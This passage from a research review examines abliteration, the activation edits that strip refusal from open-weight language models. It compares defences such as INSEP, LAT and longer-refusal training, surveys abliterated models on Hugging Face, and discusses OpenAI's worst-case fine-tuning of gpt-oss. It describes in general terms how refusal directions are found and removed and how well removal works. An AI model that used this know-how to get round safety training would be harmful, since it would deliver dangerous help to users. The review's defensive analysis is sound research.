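|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.56 |
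| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.65 | 0.93 |

After the standard edit, harm scores ranged from 0.10 for Phi-4 to 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. After the most effective edit, seven of the eight models scored between 0.81 and 0.93, and Phi-4 was no safer than the rest. Most of the variation after the standard edit therefore seems to reflect how well that edit suited each model, rather than how hard training had made the model's refusals to remove.

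OLMo-2-13B is the exception, with a score of 0.56 even after the most effective edit. Its training data alone probably do not explain this, because the smaller model from the same family reached 0.81. The eight models differ in size, architecture, pretraining and safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. A larger survey, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), covered 24 open models with up to a trillion parameters and found that architecture and the type of safety training best predicted how far refusal in a particular domain could be removed.

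These results make the granular study harder to interpret. Its most resistant models withstood one fixed edit, as Phi-4 did here, but nobody has reported testing them with an edit adjusted to each model. Their tags and refusal dialogues may have made refusal harder to remove, or may only have shifted it to activations that the fixed edit didn't target.

### Different safety training in the same model

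A cleaner way to study safety training is to vary it while keeping the model the same. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared the released model with two versions that had further adversarial training, in which a model is trained to behave well while its calculations are disturbed. One version's training disturbed the numbers that represent the words of the prompt. The other's, called latent adversarial training (LAT), disturbed activations deeper in the model.

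The researchers made the same edit to all three versions, estimating the refusal direction separately for each. They then sent 520 harmful requests.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusals after the edit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 20.4% | 16.9% to 23.9% |
| Disturbed word representations | 38.1% | 33.9% to 42.3% |
| Disturbed activations (LAT) | 16.9% | 13.7% to 20.1% |

Further training clearly affected how completely the edit worked, since one version kept almost twice as many refusals as the released model. The paper describes LAT as notably worse than the original safety training, but their intervals overlap, so the 3.5-point difference could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that LAT did not help against this edit.

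Differences in the models' activations may explain why some versions kept more refusals than others. For each version, Abbas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests lay along a single direction. The figure was 44% in the version that kept the most refusals, 49% in the released model and more than 54% after LAT. An edit to one direction can remove more of the difference when more of it lies along that direction. Three versions of one model are too few to establish that concentration makes refusal easier to remove, but the results fit the idea that refusal is more robust when it is spread across several directions.

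The method used to teach refusal can also affect how a model represents it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three separate ways: on example answers to imitate, on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

In all three models, training with reasoning produced the most distinctive refusal direction. In Llama and Qwen3, training with reasoning also made the direction grow gradually stronger through the network, while with the other two methods it peaked partway through. Training on pairs gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in each model. On StrongREJECT requests, the ASR for Gemma was 0.0%, compared with 7.9% for training with reasoning and 31.0% for plain imitation. However, the version trained on pairs refused 31.6%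 of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the one trained with reasoning refused 0.8%.

The version trained on pairs used 11,179 prompts and the other two used 20,000, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues mostly pushed the models towards refusal rather than suppressing it. Training with reasoning may spread refusal out, but these experiments did not test whether the resulting models resist abliteration.

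### Teaching longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread refusal out by changing how models word it. They used GPT-4o to help write training answers to 4,289 harmful requests. Each answer gave a neutral overview of the topic, refused explicitly, and then explained why helping would be wrong. For instance, when asked about faking email addresses for a scam, a model trained this way first explains what email spoofing is. The researchers also included 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers to keep the models useful.

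Later fine-tuning seems to displace formulaic refusals easily, and activation edits may remove them easily for a similar reason. If one strong signal produces the same few opening words every time, an edit can remove that signal with little other damage. A longer refusal that describes the particular request, declines it and justifies the decision uses more of what the model needs to write ordinary explanations, so an edit large enough to stop it should also damage other writing.

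A longer answer may also give the model more than one chance to refuse. Suppose that after an edit, a model has a 20% chance of refusing at each point where a refusal would be natural. If an answer has four such points and the chances are independent, the model refuses 59% of the time. The chances are not independent in real answers, but the example shows how a model could still refuse after its first sentence.

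The researchers trained three models and tested them on 550 harmful questions, using the most damaging form of the edit that still left at least 70% of answers coherent. They also tested general ability with MMLU exam questions.

| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals** | | | |
| Original model | 100.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Original model, edited | 20.7% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
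| Longer refusals | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Longer refusals, edited | 92.7% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| **MMLU score** | | | |
| Original model | 47.5% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Original model, edited | 46.8% | 64.0% | 59.6% |
| Longer refusals | 46.4% | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| Longer refusals, edited | 41.8% | 64.5% | 54.4% |

The edit lowered the original models' refusal rates by about 78 to 80 percentage points and the retrained models' rates by at most about 9. The original Llama model's figure of 20.7% is very close to the 20.4% that Abbas and colleagues measured with other requests, so the starting point at least looks reliable.

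The model as released scored only about 1 point lower on MMLU. Most of the loss came after the edit, when Llama lost a further 4.6 points and the smallest Qwen model lost 5.2. That Qwen model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, also rose from 26.7 to 49.5. These results support the claim that refusal had become tied to other abilities. The 3-billion-parameter model is a partial exception, because it kept most of its refusals and lost only half a point.

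Some of the answers counted as refusals may have been nonsense. The judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, and nonsense usually counts as safe. Only 89.1% of the edited Llama model's answers were coherent. If this figure and the 92.7% judged safe cover the same answers, at least 81.8% were both coherent and safe. That is less impressive than 92.7%, but still far above 20.7%.

The experiment also has no version trained on the same 4,289 requests with short refusals, so the benefit could come from the extra safety training, the longer answers or both. The researchers did not report how often the retrained models refused harmless requests, which matters because earlier work found that repetitive safety data can cause a great deal of over-refusal. The neutral overview is also a risk because, for some subjects, it could contain part of what a harmful user wants.

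Abu Shairah and colleagues also cite the models' activations as evidence. The edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 37.8% in the original version of the smallest Qwen model and by 13.4% in the retrained version. But the distance itself does not predict refusal across models. After the edit, the original Llama model had a distance of 83 and refused 21% of requests, while the retrained one had a distance of 61 and refused 93%. Refusal may require some separation, but a model can separate the two kinds of request and still answer both.

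### INSEP and earlier defences

Brugere and colleagues took a different approach with their defence, INSEP. An activation edit relies on a measurable difference between harmful and harmless requests, so they trained models to make that difference hard to find. They measured it along the refusal direction as

separability = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests)² ÷ (variance for harmful requests + variance for harmless requests).

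If the two averages are 10 and 2 and each group has a variance of 4, the separability is 8²/8 = 8. If training moves the averages to 6.5 and 5.5, the separability falls to 1²/8 = 0.125. The two groups then mostly overlap along that direction, so removing the direction takes away little information about which requests are harmful.

A model could achieve this by losing all ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent that, the training also rewards the model for repeating its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests, so it has to keep refusing by using some part of its activations that the edit does not remove. At each step, the method trains on the requests that are still easiest to tell apart.

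The researchers compared INSEP with six earlier defences, and their scoring guards against a problem that refusal rates hide. A damaged model that produces nonsense gives no harmful help, so a test of harm alone can rank it first. They therefore also measured whether answers were coherent, whether they addressed the question, and how many harmless requests the model did not refuse. The overall score is

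(1 − average harm) × the lowest of those three measures × the share of the original MMLU score that remains.

On Gemma-2-2B, a defence called AMRA reduced average harm to 0.007, lower than INSEP did. But only 17% of the model's answers addressed the question, and the model kept about 49% of its MMLU score. The overall score multiplies these two fractions by one minus the average harm, so AMRA scored 0.993 × 0.17 × 0.49, or about 0.08, compared with 0.66 for the undefended model.

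| Defence | Average harm, Qwen2.5-7B | Lowest quality measure, Qwen2.5-7B | Overall score, Qwen2.5-7B | Mean overall score, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LAT | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
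| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. Every other defence did worse than no defence on at least one model, and ReFAT did worse on five. ReFAT and ART both train a model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing. Brugere and colleagues argue that this protects only against the direction used in training, since an attacker can estimate a new one from the defended model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a related defence, DeepRefusal, and reports that removing the direction too often during training makes the model refuse too many harmless requests.

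*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, which hides the refusal signal by replacing the activations that cause refusal with random stand-ins, then adjusts later parts of the model to compensate. Truong claimed only modest success on one of two models, reporting that AMRA raised refusal after an edit by 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points on Gemma-2-9B, with a greater loss of usefulness on Gemma.

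Booster was built to resist harmful fine-tuning, and its uneven results suggest that this kind of resistance does not reliably protect against activation edits. In a separate test, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found that safeguards built to survive fine-tuning often failed against simpler changes that need no training.

INSEP's lead needs some qualification because its creators ran the comparison. They rebuilt ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the published descriptions and ran the defences mostly at their published settings. When they searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's overall score rose from 0.42 to 0.74 and circuit breaking's from 0.46 to 0.76, both still below INSEP's 0.86. Despite its higher average, the improved circuit-breaking model had a serious weakness, with a harm score of 0.82 after the standard edit.

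One of the five attacks used answers that begin with agreement, which suited INSEP because only INSEP, among the defences tested, includes training against such answers. The attackers' requests also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although the researchers report that the defence held when they used separate requests. INSEP was weakest on Mistral-7B, where harm remained between 0.23 and 0.37 for every attack.

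Someone who downloads a defended model can keep searching for a new direction that works on it. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the direction in this way, and they acknowledge that INSEP makes attacks harder but not impossible. They also left harmful fine-tuning out of the comparison because they treat it as a separate threat. They have not released the defended models, so other researchers would have to rebuild them to test either attack.

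Their checks on the scoring also show how uncertain refusal counts can be. For 500 answers from a Llama model trained with ART, phrase matching wrongly counted 163 evasive replies as compliance. For a similar set from the INSEP version, their language-model judge wrongly counted 37 harmful answers as refusals. A separate classifier produced the harm scores, so these errors do not directly affect them.

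### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined the activations at the end of the user's request and just before the answer begins.

When the models mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, their activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the answer, the activations grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse. The models seemed to represent harmfulness at the first point and the decision to refuse at the second.

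To test whether the two directions were different signals, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, as if the request were harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. The refusal direction therefore made the models more likely to decline without changing whether they classified the request as harmful.

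This suggests that an edit can suppress a refusal and leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact. The most relevant test supports this only indirectly, because it used fine-tuning rather than an activation edit. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harmfulness barely changed. The researchers used that representation to build a detector of harmful requests, which performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. Someone using a downloaded copy of the model could leave the detector out, as with SafeBeam.

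Recognising that a request is harmful makes a model safer only if it affects the answer. *HARC* (2026) found that, in five model families, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge most in the later ones. It proposes a defence that keeps the two directions coupled. If refusal depended more directly on recognising harm, an edit might have to damage that recognition to remove refusal, which may also make the model worse at understanding harmful requests.

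### How complete one edit can be

Refusal may also depend on more than one direction in a model's activations. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research from 2025 in which many different directions could each control refusal, so removing one could leave others that still control it. Asif and Amiri built RefusalGuard on a similar view. However, having several directions does not by itself make a model's safety refusals hard to remove.

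Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found activation directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might decline. Some sets concerned crime or hate speech. Others had requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as if it had a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. With a cosine of 0.5, removing one direction leaves about 87% of the other's length, so an edit that removes only one direction could miss much of the others.

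The refusals that remained after the edit were mostly unrelated to safety. When the researchers removed the direction for harmful requests, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible and similar requests. The researchers had chosen the test requests so that the unedited models refused half of those they should have declined. If that rate applies to each category, the edit hardly changed some of these refusals. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed most kinds of refusal.

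Strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The main difference was in how the model worded its refusals, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to particular subjects and styles. A shared core would explain how one edit can remove most safety refusals even though the directions differ. For abliteration to remove far fewer refusals, training would have to make the model depend less on that core, and adding new styles of refusal on top of it might not be enough.

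The refusals that remain after an edit can also make a model look safer than it is. The model may decline a vague request because details are missing, then answer once the user supplies them. A test that treats all refusals alike would count the first reply as evidence that the safeguard survived.

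## What is observed in released models

People edit open-weight models and upload the results for others to download. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News). According to the same report, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models on the platform now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways.

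### Counting modified models

Surveys of uncensored models on Hugging Face give different totals, largely because each used its own search and its own definition of what to count, so the totals can't be read as a trend. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 17,104 models, most of them by searching for terms associated with uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold each upload. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) began with 17,727 candidates, used GPT-5 to sort them, and kept 12,360.

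Only 3,471 of the 12,360 repositories held original modified models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory, 547 held merges of several models, and 178 held malicious datasets. NPR's figure probably includes many copies, because it is well above 3,471 even though it covers only abliteration and dates from about four months earlier. If NPR's 2024 figure also included copies, uploads have grown about tenfold, but the number of distinct models may have grown by less.

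The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report from the same month, attributes more than 3,500 models and 13 million downloads to a single piece of software. Both numbers come from the software's developer, and the report includes no independent check. The model count is hard to reconcile with the September survey, which found about as many original models from all methods combined. The developer may have counted copies, or the survey may have missed many models. One person can also download many models, or the same one repeatedly, so 13 million downloads does not mean 13 million users.

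There is better evidence that refusals have become easy to remove. The Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist and now requires a cheap laptop. Modified models are also spreading into other software. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub that integrate an uncensored model, recommend one, or use one by default.

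### What the counts leave out

The upload of a modified model doesn't show how well the modification worked. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instruction. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones complied with substantially more, so their labels are generally informative.

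A modified model may answer a harmful request without answering it well. The Financial Times and Alice got modified models to respond to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, but the newspaper's article does not report any expert assessment of the technical answers' accuracy. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that abliterating the largest models has uncertain results and in many cases can make them perform worse.

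Some of the harm does not depend on correct answers. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he was more worried by the way some abliterated models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes an attack. A model with no useful information about weapons could still draw an isolated person further towards violence. Filtering scientific text out of pretraining would do little to prevent this, because a model that doesn't refuse needs hardly any knowledge to encourage someone.

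There is little evidence of how people use the models, because they run on people's own computers, where developers can't see the requests. WXXI News describes a few cases, including a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Harm is better documented for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

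The counts are least informative about training data. An edited model adds one to the total whether its developer removed all the relevant biology from its pretraining text or left it in. People also choose which models to modify, and presumably prefer popular and capable ones. A model with heavily filtered data might have few modified versions because its refusals were hard to remove, because people found its answers disappointing, or because few people used it.

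### The safety gap grows with model size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, measured models' knowledge and compliance before and after removing their refusals. They tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

They measured knowledge with WMDP, the collection of harmless multiple-choice questions whose biology section O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models. They measured compliance with a new set of dangerous open-ended questions, 283 of them about biological weapons. They then multiplied the two:

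effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when the refusals are gone.

For the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% in the original models and up to 95% in the modified ones. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, accuracy multiplied by compliance goes from about 0.03 to 0.52 in the smallest and from about 0.04 to 0.81 in the largest. Anyone who tested only the original versions would see almost no difference between the smallest and largest models.

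The models probably differ in knowledge more than these accuracy figures suggest. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the same biology test, so a score of 55% may reflect very little knowledge. The smallest Llama model covers about 17% of the distance from 46% to a perfect score, and the largest covers about 72%.

In other respects, the product may overstate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answers harmless biology questions well may do worse on dangerous ones. The product also leaves out the quality of written answers. When the researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning, ratings of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. When they used an activation edit instead, ratings stayed about the same. This result is more reassuring to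 someone making the edit than CTC Sentinel's warning, but trivia is an easy test, and the researchers could not apply the edit to the 405-billion-parameter model.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the five Llama models come from three releases that may differ in their data and training. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and none of the models had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

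The arithmetic still explains why knowledge matters more in larger models. Once nearly every model complies, differences in how dangerous they are depend mainly on accuracy, and larger models have more accuracy that filtering could remove. Filtering pretraining data lowers accuracy, and in the experiments so far it had a greater effect on larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues did not compare filtered and unfiltered models, so their results show where filtering could help most, but not whether it does help.

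### What developers disclose about their data

Outsiders could learn more from released models if they knew what each was trained on. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, and noted how much of it covered choosing or filtering data for safety.

| Length of the passage on data and safety | Model families |
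|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) |

Six of the ten mention filtering training data, making it the most commonly reported of the five kinds of safeguard the researchers looked for. But some of the longer passages are about data for later training stages and contain little about filtering before pretraining. The table also measures only the length of the passages, and a developer may filter carefully without publishing anything about it or write a paragraph about a weak filter.

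Casper and colleagues add that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used for filtering. Without those details, readers can't trace a difference between two released models to their data. One model may contain less information about a dangerous subject because its developer filtered the data well, because the model is smaller, or because the developer happened to collect less text on that subject.

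Developers say even less about what happens when somebody modifies their models. Of the ten families, only gpt-oss came with published tests of modified versions. Statements about Google's and Meta's internal evaluations give no results that outsiders could check. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company also assesses its open models, and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

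Some researchers doubt that developers should be asked to filter training data. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it maliciously. The pretraining experiments on willingness partly support his objection, but it is weaker against filters that target knowledge.

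### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. They point out that developers usually report how often a model refuses as released, which is a poor guide to what it can do after further training. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch.

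The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, and others to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats.

Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below o3 on the rest. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight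 model.

Cybersecurity training made little difference. The released model never refused in those tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use. Without hints, none of the models completed a simulated network attack.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded from the results that even the adversarially trained versions did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add at most a little to the biological capability available in open models, because on most tests another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

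Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training as the modified gpt-oss, so the gap between those models and gpt-oss is probably smaller than it looks. The comparison with o3 could understate what the modified gpt-oss can do, since the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a real attacker might achieve better results. OpenAI was also assessing its own product.

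The researchers acknowledge a further weakness in judging a release by how much it adds to what is already available. Ten releases could each add very little but together push open models past a dangerous level.

The study also contains one of the few published observations of data filtering in a large released model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They gave both models the same training not to refuse requests. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had no clear effect.

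This is weak evidence against filtering in general, though Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where filtering did not work. Training data with half as many biology texts can still repeat most of the important facts many times, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* was meant to remove nearly every relevant document. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. Wallace and colleagues say that training gpt-oss on the documents the filters had removed might have raised its scores further, but they did not try it.

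Much of the study's reassurance depends on when it was published. In July 2025, a month before the study appeared, OpenAI began treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that held, open models of similar ability would have arrived between January and July 2026. Yet as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

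### What remains after release

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without a filter, because the filter is a separate program, and the developer can't monitor requests that never reach its servers. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published safety models to run alongside their open models, but these help only businesses that want to block harmful requests.

The remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, through data filtering or training methods meant to resist tampering, including the defences against activation edits described earlier. The creators of these training methods often report that they survive hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

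Because a release can't be undone, some of the most useful precautions come before it. A developer can first give access to a small group, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. None of the documentation for the ten model families mentions doing this. After publication, the developer can still withdraw the official copy and offer a safer replacement, but existing copies keep working.

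Researchers can also try to trace where a model came from. Some methods hide a watermark in the weights, and others compare two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other. Tracing could show which original models people modify most, which current counts do not establish reliably, but it cannot stop anyone from using a model. Ordinary changes such as compression, merging and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a whole platform would take millions of comparisons.

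A related technique, proof of training, could let others check developers' claims about their data. It uses cryptography to show that a model went through a particular process, such as training on data that excluded a certain kind of text, without the developer having to publish the data. At present the calculations require far too much computing power for models with billions of parameters.

According to WXXI News, the latest International AI Safety Report notes that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. An abliterated general-purpose model does not clearly fit that description, because nobody trained it for a harmful purpose and it can still write code or summarise documents. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content directly supporting unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that people could use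 to develop malware because such code has educational value.

Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their existing policies. Searching by name is a poor substitute for testing each model. About 30% of the candidates in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* were false positives, so a platform that deleted every search result would remove thousands of unrelated uploads. It would also have to find the compressed copies, which outnumber the originals by more than two to one. The developer of the software behind the 13 million claimed downloads told NPR that he is already working to keep it available if platforms start removing abliterated models.
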